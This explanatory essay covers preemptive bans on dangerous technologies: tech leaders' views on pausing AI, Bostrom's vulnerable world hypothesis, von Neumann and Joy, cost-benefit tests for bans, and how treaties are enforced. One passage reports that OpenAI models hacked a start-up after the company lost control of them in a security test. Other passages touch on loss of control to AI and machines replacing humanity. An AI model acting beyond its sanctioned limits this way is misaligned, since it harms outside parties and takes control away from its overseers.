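# Technologies that leaders of AI and space companies hope are never invented, and the case for banning them

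## The question put to Elon Musk and other technology leaders

In an interview released on 10 December 2025, the American podcaster Katie Miller asked Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX, the carmaker Tesla and the AI developer xAI, which technology he hoped nobody would ever invent. Other interviewers have since asked the heads of AI companies whether they would stop or pause AI if they could. Both questions relate to an old problem in arms control and science policy, whether to ban a technology before anyone has built or used it. Governments have tried such preemptive bans on gas shells, nuclear weapons in orbit and blinding lasers, and some people now want one on the most powerful forms of AI.

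### Musk's answer

According to the transcript of The Katie Miller Podcast's *Doge, AI, Mars, and the Future of Humanity* (2025), Miller asked Musk a series of quick questions, including which invention had made people worse. He picked short-form video. She then asked, "What's one piece of technology you hope never gets invented?" Musk repeated the question, and Miller added a half-finished follow-up, apparently asking whether he had in mind something that would destroy everyone or something that proper safeguards could make tolerable.

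He named a virus that could kill all humans, and called that an obvious choice. He then widened the answer: "generally I hope inventions that destroy consciousness are not invented." He gave no further example and did not take up the point about safeguards. Within a sentence or two he had moved on to a theory that the most interesting future is also the likeliest, on the assumption that the universe is a simulation whose makers switch off the dull ones. (The transcript is a third party's work, but Sportskeeda's *Rotting people's brains* quotes another passage of the same episode in nearly identical words.)

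The virus would cause what researchers on extreme risks call an existential catastrophe, an event that kills all humans or permanently destroys humanity's prospects. Musk did not mention AI in his answer, though many of the same researchers would put it near the top of a list of such dangers. The omission is a little odd, because he had brought up his fears about AI earlier in the interview. He told Miller that he had had nightmares about it many days in a row, and that "If I could, I would certainly slow down AI and robotics, but I can't." He also complained that people confuse what he wants with what he predicts, such as his forecast that AI and robots will make work optional.

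Miller did not ask him why he left AI out. Perhaps it was because AI already exists and so cannot be on a list of things never to invent. Or perhaps he would count a lethal AI among the "inventions that destroy consciousness" and saw no need to name it.

### What he means by consciousness

Musk did not define the word for Miller. He came closer in January 2026, when Laurence Fink, chief executive of the asset manager BlackRock, interviewed him on stage at the World Economic Forum in Davos. In Rev's transcript, *Musk Speaks at WEF* (2026), Musk uses "consciousness" and "life as we know it" almost interchangeably and calls them "precarious and delicate".

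Musk starts from the fact that nobody knows of life anywhere but on Earth. He joked that SpaceX has some 9,000 satellites in orbit and has never had to steer one around an alien spaceship. He therefore thinks it safest to assume that consciousness is extremely rare and may exist only here, in which case a single disaster on Earth, natural or man-made, could end it everywhere. He pictures consciousness as "a tiny candle in a vast darkness" and wants to settle the Moon and Mars so that it continues if Earth is lost, which he gives as the purpose of SpaceX. His assumption that consciousness is rare is a precaution rather than a finding, since the absence of aliens in low orbit is almost no evidence about the rest of the galaxy, but his argument requires only that we might be alone.

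He also told Miller that more consciousness is good because people can understand the nature of the universe only by increasing conscious awareness. He sees Mars as a backup for Earth rather than a substitute. When she made him choose between saving humanity from extinction on Earth and guaranteeing its survival on Mars, he called it a false dichotomy and then chose Earth.

On this reading, the second half of his answer covers anything that could end consciousness, which might include a nuclear war or a hostile AI as well as a virus. But if a machine can be conscious, an AI that killed every human and carried on without them would not have destroyed consciousness. A rule against "inventions that destroy consciousness" would therefore not obviously forbid such an AI, while a rule against inventions that kill all humans would forbid it. Musk did not tell Miller whether he thinks machines can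 be conscious, so it is hard to say which rule he would prefer.

### Whether they would stop or pause AI

Seven months after the podcast, Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of The Economist, interviewed Musk. She reminded him that a decade earlier he had said rapidly self-improving AI terrified him most, that in 2023 he had signed a public call for a pause, and that a year before the interview he had put the chance of killer robots wiping out humanity at 10 to 20 percent. She asked whether he had changed his view. He replied that the risk was still there but that he could see no way to halt the momentum (The Economist, *The full-length interview with Elon Musk*, 2026). He then raised, unprompted, the idea of a stop button, and said "we probably shouldn't press it" because the most likely outcome is "incredible abundance for all".

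Musk was claiming both that nobody can stop AI and that nobody should. The second claim depends on whether the gamble is worth taking, and showing that abundance is the most likely result is not enough if extinction is one of the less likely ones. Minton Beddoes challenged him on this by asking whether he would board one of his own rockets if it had a 10 to 20 percent chance of blowing up. "Yes, but let's say you can't do anything about it," he said, which repeats the claim that nobody can stop AI but doesn't defend the claim that nobody should.

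It is unclear whether Musk still holds to his estimate of the risk. When asked directly, he talked about the heat death of the universe and said only that the risk is not zero. CursDeGuvernare's *Elon Musk, interviu* (2026), a Romanian account of the conversation, nevertheless reports that he stood by the estimate.

He explained the change partly through his own history. He had helped found OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, some of its staff had left to found Anthropic, and the result was more AI, sooner. He said one could be sad about that or "join the club". *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity* (Hetzner, 2025) had reported a similar attitude a year earlier, when he said he would still want to be there to see it. His answer about the stop button does not strictly contradict what he told Miller, since a person can want to slow something down without ending it.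 Still, he moved a long way in seven months, from "I would certainly slow down" to "let's enjoy the ride". The Economist recorded the interview the day before OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had hacked a start-up after the company lost control of them in a security test, according to a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline.

Musk favours some restraint. He proposed that the leading AI companies, including Chinese ones, hold a call about safety every week or every few weeks, and that rivals get a week or two to test each new frontier model before its release. If they found a serious danger and the developer refused to fix it, they would alert the American or Chinese government, which could limit the release. He based the idea on the Motion Picture Association, through which the film industry rates its own films. Fortune (2026) summarised his position as review before release, but not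 by government. These proposals apply only to the release of existing models and would not prevent anyone from inventing one.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has gone further and tentatively backed a conditional pause. At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked whether he would advocate pausing the development of bigger models, so that regulation and society could catch up, if all the other big AI companies in the world were willing to do the same. "I think so," he replied, according to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), which quotes the exchange from the writer Robert Wright's newsletter. He added that he had always hoped developers would collaborate scientifically as artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches humans across all mental tasks) came near. In Semafor's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*,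 he had already said of shortages of computer memory and other constraints slowing the field that "it may be a good thing that it's not as fast".

By July 2026 he had turned the sentiment into a proposal. Under the plan, as Semafor reported it, the United States would set up a standards body, and developers would give it new models 30 days before launch. If the body found major risks, the frontier companies could coordinate a slowdown. The finding would trigger the slowdown, so nobody would have to want a pause in advance.

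Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, shared a stage with Hassabis at the same Davos meeting. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Hassabis gave even odds of human-level AI by the end of the decade, while Amodei thought his own earlier guess of 2026 or 2027 would not be far off. Amodei said he wished American companies had as much time as Hassabis expected. Then, according to Infinity Compliance's *AGI timelines, AI chips, and a race no one can stop*, he asked why, if he was right that it could be done in a year or two, the industry should not "slow down to Demis' timeline". But he also described Anthropic as "just one company" doing its best in an environment it had not chosen, and to gain time he recommended ending sales of American AI chips to China. Some months later, he published an essay urging the whole industry to pace itself.

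The two men gave roughly the same answer, that they would slow down if the others did. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* reported the same impression from that week in Davos, where the people racing to build the technology said everyone would probably be better off if they went slower.

Sam Altman of OpenAI has set a different limit. TechSpot's *Sam Altman says the world should accept some "bad things"* (2026) reports that he told Politico the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits, and that such things would come with the light regulation he favours. He did not extend this to "the really catastrophic risks", among which he named a serious loss of control to AI. His interviewer had asked how OpenAI and Anthropic differ on safety, not whether he would stop, so his reply should not be read as a refusal to pause. It does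 show that he, like Musk, thinks there are outcomes that no benefit would excuse.

### Why ask them, and how far to trust the answers

Miller gave no reason for her question, so any account of why people ask it of Musk is inference. The most obvious reason is that these executives fund and build the technology, so their hopes have consequences that other people's hopes lack. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* reports that Musk controls more than 80 percent of the voting shares in SpaceX. These executives also see the work from inside. Amodei told his Davos audience that some Anthropic engineers no longer write code themselves and let the model do it, months before an outsider could have measured this.

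Several of them also have a history of giving warnings. *Elon Musk agrees A.I. will hit people 'like an asteroid'* (Mollman, 2023) reports Musk's claim that he used a meeting with Barack Obama to urge regulation of AI, and Musk has also signed an open letter against autonomous weapons. These leaders say they work for humanity's future, which raises the question of what they think could end it. Before broadcasting the Davos session, the World Economic Forum's podcast host asked a colleague, Benjamin Larsen, why it was important to listen to Amodei and Hassabis. Larsen called them two of the most influential leaders shaping advanced AI and described their scientific records, but did not claim that they were disinterested.

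These leaders have a stake in how the public sees their technology. The Economist remarked that Musk's decision to look on the bright side "conveniently serves his own interests", since his companies sell AI models, build humanoid robots and plan data centres in space. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, took Altman's trade-off to mean "suck it up, so you can make us rich and powerful." Gloomy statements can be self-serving too, so they are not automatically more trustworthy. When OpenAI disclosed the hacking incident, some observers noted that a company preparing to sell shares to the public has an interest in making its tools sound powerful.

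Some of the leaders also risked little by their answers. None of Musk's companies makes viruses, so he lost nothing by hoping that nobody invents a lethal one, and he would have lost more by naming AI. His answer may still have been sincere. Hassabis agreed to a pause on the condition that every rival had already agreed, which they have not. A single reply is weak evidence even of what the speaker believes. Musk told Minton Beddoes, for example, that he has swung from exhilaration to terror about AI within one day. His claim that nothing can stop AI is a judgement about governments and treaties, and building rockets gives him no special authority on either.

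### Bans, pauses and treaties

These conversations conflate several measures that lawyers and diplomats distinguish. As far as anyone knows, nobody has made Musk's virus, so a ban on making it would be preemptive. Such a ban may cover only the use of a technology, or it may cover possession, manufacture, or the research that leads to it. The earlier the stage, the more harmless work the ban is likely to prohibit.

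The halt Chang described to Hassabis was a moratorium, meaning that it was meant to end. Some moratoriums end on a set date, and others end when a stated condition is met. The wording of that condition matters a great deal. People can check whether a halt "until an independent laboratory has tested the model" should be over, but "until society has adjusted" is so vague that the halt could end within months or never.

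Knowledge or equipment is dual use if it serves both peaceful and destructive ends. Musk gave Minton Beddoes the example of Starlink, his satellite internet service. Russian forces obtained terminals that buyers had ordered through Ukraine, and used some of them in attacks. SpaceX and the Ukrainian government responded by allowing only terminals on an approved list. This cut off the Russians but also, Musk said, many innocent people who needed the internet for work or school. Controls on dual-use technology often harm legitimate users in this way.

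Verification is how the parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. They may exchange declarations of what they own, send inspectors to each other's sites or watch from satellites. Verification has to catch cheating early enough for the others to respond, and it should let an honest party prove that it is complying. Musk's scheme for rival companies to test each other's models is a small, voluntary version. Minton Beddoes raised the usual objection, that the inspected party fears for its secrets, by asking whether Altman would not assume that Musk was trying to steal his ideas. Musk answered that a rival could test a model remotely without getting hold of it.

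The strongest form of international ban is normally a treaty. Governments negotiate a text and sign it, but signing most arms treaties only commits a country to consider joining and not to undermine the treaty in the meantime. A country becomes bound, as a "state party", once it has ratified the treaty, usually after a vote in its parliament, and enough others have ratified for the treaty to enter into force. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets out the general rules, requires states parties to perform their treaties in good faith and provides that a treaty creates no duties for a state that has not consented to it. However, customary law, which grows out of what states consistently do and accept as law, can sometimes bind a country that never joined. Many arms treaties also let a party withdraw after giving notice, often of a few months.

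A treaty of this kind imposes duties on states. It restricts SpaceX, OpenAI or a private virus laboratory only when the country they work in writes the ban into its own law and enforces it.

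## The argument for forbidding a technology before it exists

Governments usually regulate a technology after it has hurt people, as they did with road-safety laws after car crashes and drug-testing laws after poisonings. This works well enough when society survives the first accidents and learns from them. The case for a preemptive ban concerns technologies whose first accident society might not survive.

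### An urn of inventions

In his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom compared human creativity to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Once drawn, a ball cannot be put back. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care.

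Bostrom's main example is the atomic bomb. When the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, he could not know how hard it would be to build a weapon from it. It turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so difficult to make that only states have managed it. Bostrom imagines that a piece of glass, some metal and a battery had been enough to build one. The American government might have tried to ban nuclear physics, but it could not have explained the ban without revealing the secret. Physicists barred from their laboratories would have speculated about the reason, and some would have guessed right. Scientists abroad would have made the discovery independently. After the first cities were destroyed, governments might have confiscated glass and batteries, but too late and with little success.

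Bostrom's hypothesis is that the urn holds at least one black ball. More exactly, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines this condition by three features:

- States cannot watch their populations closely enough to stop every individual or small group from committing a terrible crime.
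- The world has no reliable way to solve problems that need every country's cooperation, particularly where national security is at stake.
- People's motives vary widely. Many act for money or power, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or as global economic output falling by more than half for over a decade. This threshold is well short of extinction. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

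Small risks from individual inventions can add up to a large one. Suppose each major invention carries a 0.1 percent risk of disaster, independently of the others. The chance that 1,000 inventions cause no disaster is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 percent, which leaves a 63 percent chance of at least one. If the risk per invention is 0.01 percent, the chance of at least one disaster is just under 10 percent after 1,000 inventions and about 63 percent after 10,000.

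Nobody has measured the true risk per invention, and it surely varies. Our survival so far does little to settle the question, because a civilisation that ran a 0.1 percent risk 1,000 times would avoid disaster more than a third of the time. At 1 percent, it would do so only about once in 23,000 attempts, so our survival is evidence against a risk that high, although only a civilisation that survived could examine its record. If avoiding the most dangerous lines of work halved the average risk from 0.1 to 0.05 percent, the chance of disaster over 1,000 inventions would fall from 63 to 39 percent.

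### How an invention could devastate civilisation

Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability, and a ban would serve a different purpose in each. The bomb made of glass and a battery is a Type-1 vulnerability, in which mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual can carry it out. The virus that Musk named would also be Type-1 if a small group could make it. A Type-1 weapon can be harder to make than the imaginary bomb. If five semi-skilled people could build a pathogen in a year and a single release would kill billions, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years.

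In Type-2a, the danger comes from powerful actors with strong incentives to cause harm. Bostrom's example is a nuclear standoff in which each side could destroy the other's weapons by striking first. In the Cold War, missile-carrying submarines made that nearly impossible, because enough of them would survive to retaliate. If submarines had been easy to track, each government would have had reason to attack just because it feared the other was about to. Bostrom adds in a note that a race to build superintelligent machines might put developers in a similar position, where the leader must either launch its AI before it is safe or lose its lead to someone more reckless. Amodei and Hassabis described something close to this at Davos.

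Type-2b involves millions of people who each do a little damage. Bostrom asks what would have happened if the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, and the world faced 15 or 20 degrees of warming rather than about three. No single driver or factory owner could devastate civilisation, but each would still have a reason to keep burning fuel.

Type-0 is bad luck. Everyone cooperates and considers the risk acceptable, but they are wrong. Bostrom's example is a physics experiment that starts converting ordinary matter into "strange matter" and consumes the planet. Physicists consider this extremely unlikely, but calculations can be wrong. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, American scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. The bomb yielded 15 megatons because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium.

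### Bostrom's four remedies

The first remedy on Bostrom's list is to restrict technological development. He calls a general halt unrealistic and says permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe, but he favours giving up particular lines of work. His example is laser isotope separation, a way of enriching uranium that could make bomb material with less energy and in smaller plants, a danger that slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly make up for.

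A second remedy would be to change people's motives. This might help where only a few governments hold the dangerous power, but it would do little to stop lone attackers. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction would cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 percent, since nobody knows whether an attack would take hundreds of such people or just one.

That leaves extremely effective policing within countries and strong governance between them. He argues that only the two together would protect against most vulnerabilities. Policing would stop individuals, while global governance would stop governments, including those that refused to police their own citizens. He treats bans as a partial measure, useful against dangers that somebody has already identified. A treaty banning a weapon would still be a small part of the global governance he wants.

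### Acting before the evidence is in

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described the problem with waiting until a technology's danger is clear. Early in a technology's life, people can change its course easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, factories, jobs and habits depend on it, and change is slow and expensive. This is now known as the Collingridge dilemma. Collingridge himself advised favouring technologies whose mistakes society can notice and correct.

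Waiting to correct a technology's harms until they appear fails for extinction, because nobody would be left to make the correction. A preemptive ban acts early, when a technology is easier to control but its effects are poorly understood. Its supporters accept that they will sometimes forbid something harmless. A mistaken ban has drawbacks even if it is later lifted, but extinction is irreversible. This difference weakens the demand for proof of harm, though it doesn't justify banning everything that someone can imagine going wrong.

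Bostrom also argues that international agreement may come too slowly. Countries need years to agree that a problem exists, negotiate a treaty and set up institutions to carry it out, and one reluctant government can hold up the rest for decades. Most people accepted the danger of nuclear war during the Cold War, and disarmament would have saved trillions of dollars, yet the superpowers managed only limited reductions. He thinks a biological discovery might give only hours or days of warning. For example, a laboratory could publish a result one week, and a blogger could explain how to kill millions with it the next.

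### When a ban is worth its price

None of this shows that any particular ban is a good idea. A ban is worth its price when

*share of the risk removed × probability of the loss × size of the loss > benefits forgone + cost of enforcement*

No ban works perfectly, so it matters what share of the risk a ban removes. If half of the dangerous work continues in secret or abroad, the ban removes at most half the risk.

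An imaginary laboratory technique has a 2 percent chance over 20 years of causing a pandemic that kills 50 million people, so the expected loss is one million lives. A ban would remove 30 percent of the risk and save 300,000 lives on average. But it would also prevent the technique from leading to medicines that save 10,000 lives a year, or 200,000 over the period. Enforcement would cost $10 billion, which could otherwise have saved 10,000 lives through health care at $1 million each. The ban would therefore save 300,000 lives and lose 210,000, so it would be worthwhile. If it removed only 20 percent of the risk, it would save 200,000 lives, fewer than it lost. It would have to remove 21 percent of the risk to break even.

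A ban that passes the test may still do less good than a milder rule. Suppose a licensing system removed 25 percent of the risk and led to a quarter of the ban's total loss of life. It would save 250,000 lives and lose 52,500, for a net gain of 197,500, compared with 90,000 for the ban.

Extinction changes the calculation because the loss would be so large. A 0.01 percent chance of killing all eight billion people alive is an expected loss of 800,000 lives. A ban that removed 30 percent of that risk would save an expected 240,000 lives, which would still justify it. Anyone who also counts the people who would have lived later will accept a ban with much greater drawbacks. The argument is strong because even a tiny probability of extinction can justify a ban, but nobody knows how to measure that probability, so advocates could justify almost any ban by making up a number.

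### Von Neumann on useful and harmful science

The mathematician John von Neumann (1955), in *Can we survive technology?*, agreed that the danger was serious. He had worked on nuclear weapons and sat on the US Atomic Energy Commission. He argued that industrial societies had absorbed the strains of new technology by spreading over more territory, and were now running out of room. But he dismissed bans on particular technologies as a "pseudosolution".

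Von Neumann doubted that any one technology could be suppressed, mainly because the parts of technology depend so closely on one another. In the long run, he thought, suppressing one would require ending all technological progress. He also argued that useful and harmful techniques lie so near each other that one can never "separate the lions from the lambs". He pointed out from experience that military secrecy maintains a separation for perhaps five years, and he expected any division into useful and harmful subjects to last no more than a decade.

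He then argued that a ban would have to cover the whole world, because whoever broke it would gain an advantage. An authority strong enough to enforce it everywhere could exist only if countries had already settled their quarrels, and then they would hardly need the ban. His most important objection was that forbidding invention went against the whole spirit of the industrial age, so people would accept it only after the disasters they feared had happened. Instead of bans, he recommended ending war as an instrument of policy and, failing that, making a long series of small, correct decisions.

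By the test above, von Neumann thought a ban would forgo enormous benefits and remove almost none of the risk. But the economist Matt Clancy argues in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024) that a delay of a few years can be worth having. Von Neumann seems to allow that people can hold back a dangerous subject for several years, and those years could matter a great deal if AI might soon transform society and its defences. Bostrom likewise argues that the order of inventions matters even if people will eventually invent everything that can be invented.

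Von Neumann's claim about entanglement is also stronger for whole fields than for single techniques, since physicists can forgo laser enrichment without giving up lasers. But his essay shows how poorly even a brilliant scientist foresees which technologies will need controlling. He expected deliberate intervention in the world's climate within a few decades and thought it might make the quarrels of 1955 look simple, so a treaty based on his forecast would have been decades early.

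### Joy's call for relinquishment

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, revived the question in 2000 with *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay in the magazine Wired. Nuclear weapons had needed rare materials and large facilities, but he worried that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics might put mass destruction "within the reach of individuals or small groups". He feared self-replication most, because a bomb explodes once, but an engineered germ, or a molecule-sized machine that builds copies of itself, could keep spreading. He proposed relinquishment, which meant that people should stop pursuing the most dangerous technologies and some of the knowledge behind them.

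The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, accepted nearly all of Joy's fears but thought his remedy was too broad. Kurzweil had helped to draw Joy's attention to these dangers, and often defended him against people who thought such machines were impossible. But he argued that giving up nanotechnology as a whole would mean stopping countless separate projects to make things smaller, and that giving up genetic engineering would mean cancelling treatments for cancer patients. He also thought a broad ban would drive the work underground, where only the least responsible people would have the expertise. If he is right, a ban might increase the risk.

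Kurzweil did endorse a "fine-grained" form of relinquishment. His example was a guideline from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, that researchers should not build physical devices able to replicate in the natural environment. Another safeguard would make each device fetch its copying instructions from a secure central server, so that it could not multiply on its own. He conceded that this was impossible in biology as it stood, which is a serious gap if the worry is a virus.

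For the remaining danger, he relied on defences that would improve under attack, as antivirus software had. He put the damage from computer viruses at far less than 0.1 percent of the benefit of computers and networks. He admitted that computer viruses rarely kill anyone, but thought this helped his case, because society would respond much harder to something lethal. That may be true, but the software industry learned from many small failures first, and nobody would have that chance with a pathogen that killed most of its victims in the first outbreak.

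John Seely Brown, then chief scientist at Xerox, and the researcher Paul Duguid replied to Joy in the same year with a different objection. They thought his forecast ignored how laws, markets and public opinion slow inventions down or redirect them. They pointed to genetically modified food, which had looked unstoppable until farmers and consumers resisted it.

Events since then have partly supported Brown and Duguid. Joy thought self-assembling nanotechnology was likely within 20 years, and it has not arrived. His guess that machines as intelligent as people might be possible by 2030 looks more accurate, since Hassabis now gives even odds of such machines by about that date. Brown and Duguid's argument also helps Joy in one respect, because if public resistance can redirect a technology, relinquishment is less hopeless than von Neumann thought. But public resistance works best when people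 can see what they are resisting.

### What slower science would cost

Whether people should want less of a technology depends on what it brings them. While working at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Clancy built an economic model that weighs the past benefits of science to income and health against forecasts of the harm from engineered viruses. He estimates that an average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

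If civilisation is not at risk, the case for faster science is strong. Clancy finds that new dangers would have to kill an extra 0.15 percent of the population every year, about 12 million people today, before they outweighed the benefits. The forecasts he considers best are well below that rate. They come from a 2022 tournament in which 170 people debated long-term risks and revised their estimates. About half were subject specialists, and the others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions.

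Adding the possibility that science ends civilisation makes the answer much less clear, because the specialists and the superforecasters disagree so widely about that risk. Clancy calculates that the specialists' forecasts imply an annual extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters'. In one version of the model, faster science is a mistake on the specialists' figures for anyone who values the long-term future at more than 100 years of present welfare, while on the superforecasters' figures only someone who set an extraordinarily high value on the future would object. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters. The estimates are now four years old, and he expected AI to lower some of the barriers to making biological weapons.

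Clancy studied whether to speed up science in general, not whether to ban one technique. A narrow ban loses only the benefits of the work it forbids, so the high returns he found are a stronger argument against Joy's broad relinquishment than against Kurzweil's fine-grained kind. Still, estimates of the probability differ 140-fold, which could change the conclusion in almost any case.

Clancy also describes an argument that slowing down could increase the danger. In a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, richer societies spend more on safety. Faster growth raises the risk in each year but may shorten the dangerous period enough to lower the total risk. The argument is about growth across the whole economy, so it would not justify hurrying to build the dangerous technology itself.

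### The danger of surveillance

Bostrom considers a system called the High-tech Panopticon, meant to stop every potential attacker. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones. AI programs examine the recordings as they come in and alert human officers to anything suspicious, and the officers can send a drone or a police unit. He estimates that watching the whole world would cost $140 per person per year, or under 1 percent of global output.

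The political risks of such a system would be a bigger drawback than its expense. Bostrom acknowledges that it could protect a despot from rebellion or let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. A world government could adopt a bad ideology and never allow anyone to try an alternative. If that were permanent, it would itself be an existential catastrophe, so anyone weighing the ban would have to count its probability against the ban. Building the system and leaving it switched off is only a partial answer, since someone might later switch it on. Bostrom suggests requiring several independent bodies to consent before anyone could use it, but admits it is uncertain whether this would work in practice. He does not say whether the world should build the system.

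His argument for surveillance applies mainly to weapons that almost anyone could make at home, and few technologies start out that way. While a technique still needs a specialist laboratory, governments can vet the staff, and they can have a few supervised companies supply made-to-order DNA instead of letting every customer buy a synthesis machine. Even people who dislike surveillance therefore have a reason to act early, because a limited rule now may make a far more intrusive one unnecessary later.

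### Protective technology first

An alternative to prohibition is to develop the defence before the weapon. Bostrom calls the general idea differential technological development. Governments and funders would speed up protective work, such as detecting outbreaks and filtering air, and slow, or at least not subsidise, dangerous work. Much of this needs no treaty, because a country that installs better air filters protects its people whatever its rivals do. The filters also stop ordinary infections, so the money is not wasted if the feared virus never comes.

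Developing protective technologies first helps only if someone can build a defence, and Bostrom doubts that one is possible against nuclear weapons. If attack keeps its advantage permanently, a head start protects the defenders only temporarily. The approach also requires people to guess which inventions will be protective, which brings back Collingridge's problem. It overlaps with banning too, since half of the principle is to slow dangerous work. Protection first is probably the better policy where defences are feasible and the technology has large peaceful uses, while the case for a ban is stronger where neither is true.

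### Humanity or consciousness

Any ban also has to specify what it protects. Musk's answer did not separate human life from consciousness, but one can exist without the other, and a conscious AI that outlives its makers is not the only example.

| Outcome | Does humanity survive? | Does consciousness survive? |
|---|---|---|
| A virus kills every human | No | Yes, if other animals are conscious |
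| Conscious machines outlive us | No | Yes |
| Unconscious machines replace all life | No | No, unless it exists elsewhere |
| People gradually turn themselves into machines | Depends on who counts as human | Depends on whether the machines are conscious |

Even the virus he named would not literally destroy consciousness, since it would leave apes and dogs alive. Unconscious machines are the most troubling case because the outcome might look like success from outside. The machines could go on doing science and settling other planets with nobody to experience any of it.

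The gradual case is harder to judge. In *The Singularity Controversy*, Amnon Eden (2016) distinguishes between machines that might surpass people and people who might become superintelligent by merging with technology, and complains that public debate confuses the two. In the second case, humanity might end as a biological species without anyone being killed, which some people would call a triumph. Joy doubted that a person copied into a machine would still be the same person, or even human.

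Bostrom differs again on what should be protected. The existential version of his hypothesis refers to the extinction of "Earth-originating intelligent life" or the permanent loss of its potential to realise value. Intelligent machines might count as such life, so the death of every human would not necessarily be extinction. It could still be a permanent loss of that potential, depending on what the machines were like.

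A law to protect consciousness would need a way to tell whether a machine is conscious, and no accepted test exists. A program trained on human writing can describe feelings whether or not it has them, so asking it wouldn't help. Consciousness researchers disagree about what to look for instead. Supporters of integrated information theory look at the hardware's physical structure and conclude that an ordinary digital computer has almost no consciousness, whatever program it runs. Supporters of global workspace theory look at how a system shares information among its parts, and could accept that the right program on the same computer is conscious. A court could not settle that dispute, and a company accused of building an unconscious successor to humanity could find respectable experts to defend it.

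Human survival is the better legal standard. People disagree about who is human in borderline cases, but everyone can recognise that a population has died. But "destroys humanity" describes a result, and a preemptive ban has to apply before that result occurs. Its drafters therefore have to name something an inspector could find, such as a stock of a listed virus or a machine for making DNA.

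## Why such bans are hard to enforce

A ban works only if the people it binds obey it. The simplest account of why they would is that a party complies when

*chance of detection × penalty > gain from cheating*

Suppose a secret weapons programme would be worth $10 billion to a government, and its discovery would bring sanctions costing $50 billion. If inspectors have a 30 percent chance of finding the programme, the expected penalty is $15 billion and the government does better to comply. If they have a 15 percent chance, the expected penalty is $7.5 billion and the government does better to cheat. At 20 percent, the expected penalty equals the programme's value. Slow projects are easier to deter because inspectors have more time to find them. If inspectors have a 10 percent chance of finding a project in any one year, they have a 41 percent chance of catching one that takes five years, but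 only about a 5 percent chance if it takes six months.

The threat of a penalty also has to be believable. A country's courts can punish a company that breaks the law, but *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) points out that no outside authority can force countries to comply, so governments generally rely on reciprocity, in which each holds back for fear that the others will stop doing so. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) gives the example of Hitler, who at first did not order the bombing of British cities because he expected Britain to retaliate.

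Governments may also prefer not to punish violations. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank sceptical of arms control, complains that Washington avoids acting on violations in order to protect the agreement, and keeps observing its terms long after the other side has stopped. If the government in the example thinks discovery would lead to sanctions only half the time, the expected penalty at a 30 percent chance of detection falls to $7.5 billion, which is again less than the gain from cheating.

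### When punishment comes too late

The rule works only if other governments can still punish a cheater after it succeeds. But some weapons would protect their owner from punishment as soon as they worked, so inspectors would have to catch the programme before then. If they had a 30 percent chance of catching it, but two-thirds of that chance came after the weapon was finished, their chance of catching it in time would be 10 percent. The expected value of a $50 billion penalty would then be $5 billion, half of what the government stood to gain.

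A virus that killed everyone would leave nobody to impose a penalty. Most governments would never want to release one, but the threat of a penalty would not deter the people Nick Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", who would destroy civilization even if they were harmed too. It also would not deter a laboratory that believed its work was safe, because the laboratory would not expect to be penalized. Threatening to retaliate in kind would fail too, since no sane government would respond to one such virus by releasing another.

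Deterrence also doesn't prevent every violation. A landmine treaty that prevents nine violations in ten is a great success, but the same rate is worth little for a technology if the tenth violation kills everyone. A ban on such a technology therefore has to stop the work before it is finished, for example by controlling materials and equipment, rather than rely mainly on fear of punishment.

### The number of actors

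The more actors a ban covers, the less likely it is that all of them will comply, even if each is very reliable. If each of 200 actors has a 99 percent chance of complying, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all of them comply is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13 percent. With two actors it would be 98 percent. To raise the chance for 200 actors to 90 percent, each would have to be about 99.95 percent likely to comply.

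Real decisions are not independent. If all 200 always made the same choice, the chance of full compliance would be 99 percent. Good inspections make their choices more alike because they deter everyone at once. But one violation can give others a reason to cheat.

Scharre and Lamberth find that arms control is easier when few countries need to agree. The United States and the Soviet Union reached complicated agreements during the Cold War despite their hostility, partly because many of those agreements needed only two signatures. If private laboratories could develop a technology, the number of groups able to violate a ban on it would be far larger than the number of governments.

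### What inspectors might see

All of this makes early and reliable detection very valuable, yet governments often refuse the inspections that would provide it. Coe and Vaynman (2019) try to explain this refusal in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, and rivals could often keep the same balance of power for less money by agreeing to arm less. The usual explanation for their failure to agree is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. But a country can show that it isn't cheating by allowing inspections, so this explanation leaves open why it would refuse them.

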